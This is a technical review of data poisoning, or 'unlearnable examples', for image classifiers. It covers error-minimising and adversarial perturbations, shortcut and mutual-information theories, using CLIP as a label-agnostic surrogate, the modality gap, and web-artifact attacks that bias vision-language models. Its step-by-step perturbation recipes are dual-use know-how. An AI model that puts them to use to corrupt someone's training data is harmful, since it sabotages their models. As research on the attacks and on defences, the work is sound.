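# Label-agnostic data poisoning with vision-language models: text-image concept misalignment and transfer across supervised tasks

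## Background: poisoned training images and vision-language models

Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves worse or differently. Suppose a photographer who sells pet pictures wants to keep companies from training image classifiers on them without permission. Before putting the pictures online, she adds a pattern to each that is too faint for customers to notice. She expects companies to classify the pictures by breed, so she computes the patterns from 37 breed labels. But a company then downloads the pictures and labels them only "cat" or "dog".

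Whether the patterns added to poison training images do any harm depends on how they were made, and the best-known early methods all start from labels. Someone might be able to make them without labels by using a model that already recognises beagles, dogs and animals as distinct concepts. Vision-language models, which learn from images together with their texts, come close to being such a model.

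### Kinds of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on inputs in general. In an early case, spam emails stuffed with words from legitimate mail led filters trained on them to flag good messages. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor ties a wrong prediction to a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, and the model works normally when the trigger is absent. An adversarial attack in the usual sense happens after training, when somebody alters the input to the finished model.

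The photographer is attempting availability poisoning in what NIST calls its clean-label form. She controls the images and someone else attaches the labels.

Researchers who present poisoning as protection call the altered pictures unlearnable examples. These are training images with a small perturbation added to stop a model from learning their real content. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish such data from availability poisoning mainly by intent, and accept that the same technique can count as an attack, depending on who uses it. The person who perturbs the images is often called the "defender" or "protector", and the person who trains on them the "attacker" or "hacker". Because those terms favor the person who perturbs the images, this report uses "poisoner" and "trainer", whether the purpose is protection or attack.

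### Two early constructions

The poisoner's problem has two levels. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write it as

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathcal L\big(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label and $\delta_i$ the perturbation. $F$ is the trainer's network with parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal L$ measures how wrong its predictions are. The trainer fits the network to the perturbed images (right half), and the poisoner chooses perturbations so that the fitted network does badly on new, clean images (left half). The bound $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change allowed to any pixel. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour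 value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Nobody can solve this directly for a neural network of useful size, because each improvement to the perturbations would require working backwards through the whole training run. Two methods from 2021 replaced it with an easier problem. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places both methods in the first of four stages of this research, but later work keeps reusing their formulas.

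**Error-minimising noise.** Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, turned the poisoner's maximisation into a second minimisation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step finds noise that makes each image as easy as possible to label correctly, and the outer step trains a network on the result. That network is a surrogate, a stand-in for the trainer's unknown model. The procedure alternates between the two:

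1. Train the surrogate on perturbed images for a few batches (10 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes). The number has to stay low. A surrogate trained to the end would already fit the real content, and the noise would have little error left to remove.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $x'_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f'(x'_t),y))\big)$. The step size $\alpha$ is a tenth of the budget, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips any change that exceeds the budget.
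3. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed images, and repeat from the first step until it falls below a threshold.

A network trained on these images reaches a very low loss almost immediately because the noise predicts the label. With the loss so low, further training does little to teach the network features such as fur or ears. The noise is a shortcut, an easily learned pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is absent from clean test images.

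Huang and colleagues made two forms of noise. Sample-wise noise is a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image. Class-wise noise is one perturbation $\delta_{y_i}$ for all images with the same label, so the photographer would make 37 patterns and reuse each across a breed. They also found that purely random class-wise patterns disrupt training, though stopping early, around the fifteenth pass through the data, avoids most of the damage. Random noise that differed from image to image had almost no effect. Much of the effect of class-wise noise therefore comes from the regular link between pattern and label.

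**Adversarial perturbations as poison.** Fowl and colleagues went the other way. They took a network already trained on clean data, froze its parameters at $\theta^*$, and searched for perturbations that raise its loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i\big)$$

These are ordinary adversarial examples, the kind used to fool trained models, saved as training data with their original labels. A class-targeted variant instead minimises $\mathcal L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),g(y_i))$, where $g$ maps each class to a different, wrong one, so all dog images might be perturbed towards "cat".

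The following figures are for ResNet-18, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Construction | Where the label enters | Test accuracy, clean training | Test accuracy, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | The loss | 94.77% | 19.93% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | The loss, and the choice of pattern for each image | 94.95% | 16.42% |
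| Adversarial, untargeted | The training of the frozen network, and the loss | 94.56% | 6.25% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | The training of the frozen network, and the wrong class $g(y)$ | 94.56% | 7.25% |

Fowl and colleagues explain that a poisoned network can score below chance because it learns real features but associates them with the wrong labels. Their network fits its poisoned training images almost perfectly (99.99%) but correctly classifies only 6.16% of the clean originals. For example, if the poisoner pushes dog pictures towards "cat" and leaves the label as "dog", the network learns to associate faint cat features with "dog" and later classifies clean cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the original labels with those the frozen network gave the perturbed images, test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

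Huang and colleagues reported that sample-wise adversarial noise could not stop a network from learning, but Fowl and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result with it. The most likely reason is that Fowl and colleagues searched for the noise more thoroughly. They ran the search for 250 steps instead of 20 and allowed for the random crops and flips commonly used in training.

Neither method withstood adversarial training, in which the trainer applies new perturbations to the images throughout training so that the network learns to ignore small changes. This brought accuracy back to 83% on the class-targeted poisons. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) showed that it also defeats error-minimising noise, and proposed a version of the noise optimised to withstand adversarial training.

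If the photographer used class-wise noise, her patterns still predict "cat" or "dog" in principle, because each pattern belongs to one breed and each breed to one species. In a similar test, Huang and colleagues computed patterns on narrow classes of ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and applied them to broad CIFAR-10 classes, putting the golden retriever pattern on every dog and the Siamese pattern on every cat. Accuracy fell to around 10%, but the networks learned some useful features in the first pass through the data, and Huang and colleagues conjectured that noise made for fine-grained classes can work less well on generic ones. The photographer's position is worse, since her dogs carry many patterns instead of one. And if the company sorted the pictures by indoors and outdoors, a breed pattern would carry almost no information about the label. Both constructions assume that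 poisoner and trainer use the same labels. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) named this assumption label-consistency and showed that both constructions depend on it.

### How CLIP connects images and text

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of outputs, so a poisoner who uses one as a surrogate is tied to that list. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), an OpenAI model that has no such list. CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns text into a vector of the same length. Both vectors, called embeddings, lie in one shared space.

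Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768, and scales all embeddings to length one. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ that of text $j$. Their dot product is then the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Multiplied by a learned scale factor $e^t$, it gives a score $s_{ij}=e^t\,u_i\cdot v_j$ for every possible pairing. The contrastive loss is

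$$\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term rewards the encoders for matching each image to its text among all the texts in the batch, and the second rewards them for matching each text to its image. Lowering the loss pulls true pairs together and pushes the $N^2-N$ false pairs apart.

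CLIP can also classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes one text per class, embeds the texts and the picture, and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet's thousand classes without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. For the photographer's pictures, 37 texts give a breed classifier and two texts give a cat-or-dog classifier, while each picture's embedding stays the same. Because the picture embeddings don't depend on any one label set, CLIP is an attractive surrogate for label-agnostic poisoning, in which perturbations are made without the trainer's labels and are intended to work under many label sets.

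A latent concept is a direction or region in the embedding space that roughly corresponds to a recognisable idea such as "dog". Text-image concept misalignment occurs when a model places a concept's text and its images in different parts of that space. For example, the word "boxer" alone could mean a breed of dog or an athlete, and Radford and colleagues found that the prompt "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." worked better. Misalignment may already exist, or a poisoner may create it with a small perturbation that moves an image's embedding towards the wrong text. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples despite its broad training.

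The original CLIP classified pets with over 90% accuracy but did poorly on satellite images, tumour detection and counting objects. It would therefore be a worse surrogate for a hospital that wanted to poison its scans than for a photographer who wanted to poison their photos.

### What the poisoner knows, and what counts as success

The poisoner cannot change her images after she releases them. From then on, as Zhang and colleagues stress, the trainer controls everything, including any compression or restoration before training. The poisoner chooses the budget and the surrogate model, but she does not know the trainer's architecture or training recipe. In *To See is Not to Learn*, which studies the protection of image-text data against fine-tuning, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases, in which the poisoner knows the exact model, only its family, or nothing about it. They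 consider the last case the most realistic.

Fowl and colleagues assumed an unknown architecture and training routine, but their poisoner knew the labels and could perturb the entire training set. A label-agnostic poisoner does not know the labels and, in the hardest version, does not know the task either. An early experiment suggests how much the task matters. Huang and colleagues perturbed the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. A network trained on the mixture recognised those 50 in clean photographs 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. Yet the same kind of network still did well on the 50 when used to judge whether two clean photographs showed the same person, because it had learned what distinguishes one face from another by training on the other people's photographs.

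The standard measure of poisoning success is accuracy on clean test images, compared with that of the same network trained on clean data. Chance level also matters, and it varies with the label set. An accuracy of 55% is close to chance on an evenly split cat-or-dog test but far above it with 37 breeds, so testing a label-agnostic claim requires a separate baseline for each label set.

When the trainer also has clean images, the fair comparison is with a network trained on the clean images alone. Huang and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10 with sample-wise error-minimising noise and measured 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when training on only the clean 20%. The perturbed images added little, which may be enough for an owner who only wants her own images to be useless. Somebody who wants to damage the model needs accuracy to fall below the clean-only figure. *Towards Provably Unlearnable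 Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports such a case, in which accuracy was 69.68% with half the data clean and half perturbed, and 91.16% with the clean half alone.

Low test accuracy can mean that a network learned nothing or that it learned the wrong thing. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) therefore adds a second measure, which compares how many of a network's parameters stay "learnable" in poisoned and clean training, using a threshold set on the clean-trained network. With class-targeted adversarial poison, the number is almost the same as in clean training. The network keeps learning throughout, as Fowl and colleagues' relabelling experiment would suggest, so "unlearnable" describes those images poorly.

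## Theory: when one set of perturbations can work under several label sets

The photographer's patterns can mislead the company's network only if the network learns them, and training encourages this only if the patterns help predict the company's labels. The most common explanation of availability poisoning is that the patterns act as shortcuts. If so, whether a set of patterns still works after the labels change depends mostly on what the patterns predict.

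### Poison patterns as shortcuts

The main evidence for this account comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. They fitted a linear model, which uses only weighted sums of pixel values, to the perturbations alone from several poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, giving each perturbation the label of its original image. The model got 100% of the training labels right on error-minimising noise and on class-targeted adversarial noise, and 91.5% on untargeted adversarial noise, compared with 49.9% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations were therefore linearly separable (a linear model can classify all of them correctly) or close to it, although nobody had designed them to be.

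Separability could still have been a by-product. Yu and colleagues therefore made noise that had little else going for it:

1. Give each class one corner of a high-dimensional cube, and scatter random points around that corner, one for each image.
2. Turn every coordinate of a point into an 8×8 block of equal pixels, which gives a coarse mosaic.
3. Scale the mosaic down until it is barely visible and add it to an image of the same class.

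This takes less than three seconds and requires neither a surrogate model nor access to the images. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.69% to 13.54%, lower than with error-minimising noise, which took about an hour to compute. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it fell from 79.7% to 11.0%, still well above the 1% expected from guessing. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods that make data hard to learn, uses "shortcut" only for patterns made this way, without a surrogate's gradients, whereas Yu and colleagues use it for any easily learned pattern that predicts the training label.

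They conclude from experiments, without a theorem, that linear separability is sufficient for a successful attack. One of their tests suggests that it isn't always enough. When they skipped the second step, the noise was still separable, but test accuracy stayed high when training used ordinary random cropping and flipping. So the noise also has to survive whatever the trainer does to the images.

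Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) provide more recent support in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, where they used a linear model as their only surrogate. They designed the perturbations so that the model would predict the label from the perturbation and get as little information as possible from the rest of the image. Computing the perturbations for CIFAR-10 takes under a minute on one graphics processor, and they cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. Liu and colleagues also found that deep networks trained on various kinds of unlearnable data behave more like linear models, and they propose this as the underlying mechanism.

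The training rule explains why a network might neglect fur and ears once it has a shortcut. Suppose the network gives class $k$ the score $z_k$ and the probability $p_k$. For the usual classification loss, the gradient that updates the parameters $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta}=\sum_k\big(p_k-\mathbf 1[k=y]\big)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial\theta}$$

where $\mathbf 1[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the pattern alone pushes the correct class's probability close to 1, every bracket is close to 0 and the parameters hardly move. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* reports measurements that fit this. Its experimenters searched for the small change to one layer's parameters that would alter the training loss the most. For most kinds of unlearnable data, that change had less effect than in clean training. Class-targeted adversarial poison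 was again the exception.

### Evidence against separability as a full explanation

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found a counterexample in autoregressive noise. Each class has its own rule for computing a pixel's value from those of its neighbours. A linear model could fit only 39.58% of the perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached only 13.77% accuracy on clean ones. A small two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same local filters across an image, separates the noise easily. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore suggest that "simple" describes effective perturbations better than "linearly separable".

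Which patterns are simple to learn depends on the network. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, trained several architectures on autoregressive poison. ResNet-18's accuracy dropped from 94.45% to 17.41%, but a two-layer network without convolutions scored 56.75%, about the same as after clean training. If linear shortcuts fully explained why poisoning works, a linear classifier's accuracy should also drop sharply, but one trained on error-minimising noise still scored 32% on clean images, compared with 39% after clean training.

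The trainer sees only the perturbed images, never the noise alone. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) fitted linear models to perturbed images. Accuracy was 48.75% on autoregressive images and 48.04% on clean ones, compared with 76% to 100% for seven other kinds of poison. A trainer who screened downloads for images that are suspiciously easy to classify would therefore miss autoregressive poison.

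Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested the belief that poisoned networks learn only the shortcut. They saved a ResNet-18 after every pass through the poisoned data, froze everything but its last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. If the frozen layers had learned nothing useful, the network should have done no better than an untrained one, which reached 35.97%. The results for the best saved networks are as follows.

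| Poison in the training data | Best accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 34.09% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 39.56% |
| Autoregressive | 58.73% |
| Random, class-wise | 66.79% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 69.99% |

Random class-wise noise is a perfect linear shortcut, and a network trained on it ends at chance level after first learning a good deal about the images. With random and autoregressive noise, useful features appear early in training and then decay, so a network does not always learn the shortcut before any content. With adversarial poison, the features keep improving throughout training. Only error-minimising noise came close to preventing useful learning.

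A trainer with 5,000 clean images would do better to train a new network on them than to retrain the poisoned one. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on that many clean images, a tenth of CIFAR-10, reached 82.6% accuracy. The retraining result matters more to an owner who objects to a company's network containing anything learned from her pictures, because a network with low test accuracy may still have learned from them.

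### Mutual information and Bayes error

Zhu and colleagues propose a different quantity to replace separability. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They apply it to the features that a trained network computes from a clean image and from its poisoned version. If the poison works, they argue, the poisoned features should reveal less about the clean ones. Direct estimates are unreliable for vectors this long, so they project the features onto 2,000 random directions and average the one-dimensional estimates. Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 include these:

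| Training images | Linear model's accuracy on the noise | Linear model's accuracy on the images | Mutual information | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 47.99% | 0.712 | 94.45% |
| Random noise | – | – | 0.675 | 94.11% |
| Error-minimising | 99.32% | 99.37% | 0.640 | 24.17% |
| Adversarial | 86.53% | 56.96% | 0.587 | 11.21% |
| Autoregressive | 42.09% | 48.13% | 0.562 | 17.41% |
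| Zhu and colleagues' own method | 99.89% | 99.91% | 0.497 | 9.95% |

The rank correlation between the loss of mutual information and the loss of accuracy was 0.78. The correlation between linear separability and the loss of accuracy was 0.03 when separability was measured on the noise and 0.28 when it was measured on the images. These results favour mutual information over linear separability, though they come from only about ten kinds of noise.

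The theory behind it is weaker than the correlation. Write $Z$ for the clean features, $Z'$ for the poisoned ones, and $R$ for a classifier's expected error. Zhu and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\text{clean}}\le R_{\text{poisoned}}-4\,I(Z,Z')+4\,H(Y)+\tfrac12\,d(Z,Z')$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty in the labels, and $d$ measures how far apart the two sets of features lie. The proof assumes that clean features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution within each class and that poisoning adds a Gaussian shift, along with some technical conditions. When mutual information falls, the right-hand side rises. But the right-hand side is only an upper bound on the error, so the theorem allows for a poison that lowers mutual information and does no harm.

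Something close to that happens in their own data. In ordinary training, error-minimising noise lowers mutual information by 0.072 and accuracy by 70 points. Under adversarial training, it lowers mutual information by 0.073 and accuracy by half a point. Part of that 0.073 drop comes from adversarial training itself, where even random noise lowers mutual information by 0.052. Even so, we clearly can't tell whether a poison works from the drop in mutual information alone.

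Their second theorem gives an upper bound on mutual information that shrinks as the poisoned features within each class cluster more tightly. Their method, based on this bound, pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes different classes apart, which gave the 9.95% in the table. This requires class labels, so a label-agnostic poisoner would have to group the images by something else, such as the concepts they show.

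Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try almost the opposite of a shortcut. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution:

$$\beta=\mathbb E_x\big[1-\max_c p(c\mid x)\big]$$

It is zero if every image has only one possible label and grows as classes overlap. Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimate it from a vote among the labels of each image's neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight, and then perturb the images to split the vote more evenly. On CIFAR-10 the estimate rose from 0.057 to 0.245, and a network trained entirely on the perturbed images scored 28.12%.

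The word "provably" in their title refers only to two results about Bayes error. With small enough steps, the procedure never lowers the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed sample, and the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. Neither result establishes how well a trained network will do on clean images, whose Bayes error the poisoner cannot change. A perfect shortcut, for example, reduces the Bayes error of the training data to zero, yet clean accuracy collapses. The method also needs the labels, and for photographs it needs an embedding model in which to compare neighbours.

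### What the patterns must predict

None of these theories was made for a trainer who chooses new labels, but the shortcut account extends to that case easily. Let $P$ be the pattern on an image and $Y$ the label that the trainer later assigns. The information that the pattern carries about the label is

$$I(P;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid P)$$

$I(P;Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the pattern, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, measured in bits. If $I(P;Y)=0$, the pattern does not help predict the label, so there is no shortcut. If $H(Y\mid P)=0$, the pattern determines the label. Zhu and colleagues' quantity differs because it compares clean features with poisoned features.

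Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. The poisoner adds either four patterns, one for each concept, or two patterns, one for animals and one for vehicles. The last column gives the training accuracy a classifier would reach using only the pattern.

| Patterns | Trainer's labels | Bits needed | Bits carried | Best guess without the pattern | Accuracy from the pattern alone |
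|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Cat, dog, car, truck | 2 | 2 | 25% | 100% |
| Four | Animal, vehicle | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Four | Indoors, outdoors (evenly split, independent of the concept) | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two | Cat, dog, car, truck | 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% |

With two patterns and four labels, the animal pattern only narrows the label to cat or dog. To reduce its training loss further, the network must tell cats from dogs and cars from trucks, either by using the content of the images or by memorising them. Patterns for narrow concepts also predict any broader label that groups those concepts, so a poisoner who is unsure how finely the trainer will label should prefer narrow concepts.

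Real labels are rarely independent of the concepts. If 80% of the cats and dogs were photographed indoors and 90% of the cars and trucks outdoors, the four patterns would carry about 0.4 bits of information about the setting. Guessing the setting from the pattern alone would be right 85% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "outdoors". The patterns would therefore act as a partial shortcut for a label the poisoner had never considered.

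Linear algebra gives a further reason why one set of patterns can serve many label sets. If none of the $K$ patterns $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K$ is a weighted sum of the others, then for any split into two groups there is a weight vector $w$ with $w\cdot\delta_k=+1$ for every pattern in one group and $-1$ for every pattern in the other. Four patterns can be split into two groups in seven ways, and the photographer's 37 breed patterns in about 69 billion. A linear model can separate the groups in any of these splits using the noise alone. Separating them gets harder as the number of patterns grows. If the patterns are equally strong and at right angles to one another, and the groups are equal in size, the gap between the groups shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. This fits Huang and colleagues' conjecture that noise made for narrow classes can work less well on broad ones. The images underneath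 the patterns make separation harder still.

A perturbation works only if the network can easily use the information it carries. Random noise that differs for each training image identifies the image, and so in principle its label, but Huang and colleagues found that it had almost no effect. A network would have to memorise 50,000 separate patterns to exploit it. A useful pattern has to recur recognisably on many images that will share a label.

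If the poisoner chooses patterns only by concept $C$, then $I(P;Y)\le I(C;Y)$, so the pattern carries no more information about the label than the concept does. Such perturbations can remain effective when the data are relabelled by the concepts they track, or by broader groupings of those concepts. They cannot remain effective under every relabelling, which limits what "label-agnostic" can mean.

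The poisoner can track more concepts by using more patterns or by splitting the perturbation budget. To cover the indoor/outdoor label as well, she would need eight patterns, such as "cat indoors" and "truck outdoors". Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number, so ten concepts would require 1,024 patterns, with about 49 CIFAR-10 images for each. With enough concepts, every image would have its own pattern, and a network can't easily use such patterns. Alternatively, she could superimpose one faint component per concept, but four equal components whose sum must stay within a budget of 8/255 get only 2/255 each.

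The rule is reversed when the poisoner makes classes overlap, as in the Bayes-error approach. If she makes animals hard to tell from vehicles, the four-way task becomes harder too, because an image that could be either also has an uncertain four-way label. But if she only makes cats hard to tell from dogs, the animal/vehicle task is unaffected. By definition, the Bayes error under broad labels can never exceed the error under narrower labels that subdivide them. A poisoner should therefore blur the broadest distinctions if she relies on overlap, and mark the narrowest ones if she relies on shortcuts.

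All of this assumes one label per image. Segmentation requires a label for every pixel, and a pattern that marks the whole image as "dog" does not show where the dog ends. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* argues that class-based patterns suit only classification and that shortcuts for different tasks conflict.

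## Measurements: how far text and image concepts disagree in pretrained models

A poisoner without labels needs another way to tell which concept each picture shows. She can use CLIP if its text embedding for "dog" matches pictures of dogs better than pictures of anything else. If the text and image embeddings are misaligned, the photographer could mistakenly put her dog pattern on some of the cats. She might also be able to use the misalignment to mislead whatever network a company trains on her pictures.

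Some misalignment is already in the pretrained model, such as a mix-up over the word "boxer", and some is induced by perturbing an input. Measuring the existing misalignment doesn't show how easy it is to induce more, because a model that makes few mistakes on ordinary photos can still be easy to mislead with perturbed ones.

### The modality gap and its causes

The best-studied form of existing misalignment is the modality gap, which Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described in *Mind the Gap*. They embedded 5,000 photos and their captions with CLIP and subtracted the mean text embedding from the mean image embedding:

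$$\vec\Delta_{\text{gap}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i$$

The mean image embedding and the mean text embedding were 0.82 apart. Every embedding has length one, so the largest possible distance between the means is 2. Images and texts occupy separate regions of their shared embedding space.

Liang and colleagues traced the gap partly to how the encoders are initialized. A network's embeddings tend to lie in a narrow cone, even before training. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two different inputs was 0.99. Each random initialization produces a different cone, so CLIP's image and text embeddings are already separated when training begins.

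Training then keeps the image and text embeddings apart. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other and recalculated the contrastive loss. At CLIP's learned temperature of 1/100 (the inverse of its scale factor), the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82, but at higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. They also trained two small CLIP models from scratch. In one, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they removed nearly all of the gap before training, and it grew from 0.04 to 0.75.

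Later work attributes more of the gap to the loss. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained after training in an idealised experiment that excluded the other proposed causes, and suggests the name "contrastive gap". In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) used only images. They gave two image encoders identical starting weights and showed them differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings overlapped at the start but separated almost immediately. Mager and colleagues argue that the loss rewards distance between mismatched pairs, and that two independent encoders can create some of that distance by moving their entire sets of embeddings apart.

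By contrast, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that the loss is lowest when the gap is zero, even if each modality is confined to a cone. A gap remains only if the image and text embeddings collapse into two different lower-dimensional subspaces, in which case it shrinks to the smallest possible angle between them. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) instead attributes the gap to an information imbalance, since a picture usually contains much more than its caption mentions. The findings conflict partly because Yi and colleagues' theorems describe the best possible solution, while Mager and colleagues observed where training actually led. The cause of the gap remains unsettled, but whether the gap differs between concepts matters more to a poisoner.

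### The gap in newer models

The gap persists in most of the newer models measured. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, examined several versions of CLIP and of SigLIP, a Google model that scores each image-text pair separately. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the mean image and text embeddings. When they searched a mixed collection of images and texts, items of the same modality as the query almost always ranked above the matching item of the other modality.

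The size of the gap varies between models and is a poor predictor of their performance. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder grows, while zero-shot performance follows a different pattern. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) plots the embeddings of Vietnamese models in two dimensions and reports a clear gap for SigLIP but no apparent gap for CLIP.

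Many newer systems attach a vision encoder to a large language model. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) reports a substantial gap between video and text embeddings in four of these, Qwen2VL, Qwen3VL, InternVL3 and Tarsier, but a much smaller one in LLaVA-NeXT. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) finds that in models of this type, such as PaliGemma and Qwen, each unit of image input carries much more meaning than each unit of text when it enters the language model. The early layers therefore work mainly on the text and leave the visual information for later. The gap in these models may have a different mechanism from CLIP's, so a poisoner can't assume that a remedy for CLIP's gap would work on them.

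### Why a large gap need not confuse concepts

Suppose the gap came from one constant vector $g$ added to every text embedding. Leaving aside the rescaling to length one, a picture $u$ would get this score for class $c$:

$$u\cdot(v_c+g)=u\cdot v_c+u\cdot g$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't change which class scores highest. The texts for "dog" and "cat" could both lie far from all pictures, and CLIP would still classify the pictures correctly.

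Real gaps are not quite so harmless to tamper with. Sharma and Saxena shifted the images instead of the texts. Let $w$ be the gap direction and $\bar\beta$ the images' average position along it. Subtracting that average gives

$$(u-\bar\beta w)\cdot v_c=u\cdot v_c-\bar\beta\,(w\cdot v_c)$$

The last term now depends on the class, so the shift gives each class a fixed bonus or penalty, regardless of the picture. This changed 27% of predictions; none would have changed if all class texts had the same position along $w$, because the bonuses would have been equal. Average accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%, because 7.8% of the pictures went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. The other changed predictions moved from one wrong class to another. Subtracting the entire mean of each modality instead raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

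The gap is therefore partly entangled with the classes, but its size doesn't measure how badly CLIP confuses them. Liang and colleagues' tests support this. Enlarging CLIP's original gap raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8% at the best setting, while the best gap for satellite images was smaller than the original and raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, separated the gap from the concepts more directly. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few learned features, on six models from the CLIP and SigLIP families. Most features responded to both images and text, and represented things like colours, objects and actions. A few strong features responded to only one modality, for example badly cropped photos. Removing these nearly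 closed the gap and preserved performance in retrieval and zero-shot classification. The test could have missed some entanglement because it used the autoencoders' reconstructions, which kept only about 74% to 89% of the embeddings' variation.

### Concepts tied to the wrong things

Errors about particular concepts are more relevant to a poisoner than a general offset. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, searched for cases in which a model links a concept to an unrelated visual detail:

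1. They collected about 87,000 logos, symbols and scraps of text from a web dataset of captioned images.
2. They pasted each one onto a few pictures from the wrong classes and counted how often the model switched to the target class.
3. They kept the most effective ones, looked for the best position, and tested them on new pictures.

Brown logos biased predictions toward "brown hair", and the word "Retirement" biased them toward "senior". To rule out cases where a logo had hidden something important, Qraitem and colleagues counted only pictures that the model still classified correctly with the same spot masked. Attack success rates reached 90% with one type of artifact and nearly 100% when text was combined with symbols. CLIP was the most vulnerable. SigLIP and LLaVA, which connects a vision encoder to a language model, did moderately better, and more careful filtering of the training data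 helped only slightly.

This is evidence of existing misalignment even though the experiment altered pictures, because the models had already learned the links from the web and the pasted items exposed them. The items were plainly visible, at a tenth of the picture's size, so the photographer could hardly use them on pictures she wants to sell. She can learn little from the success rates about what a faint pattern could do.

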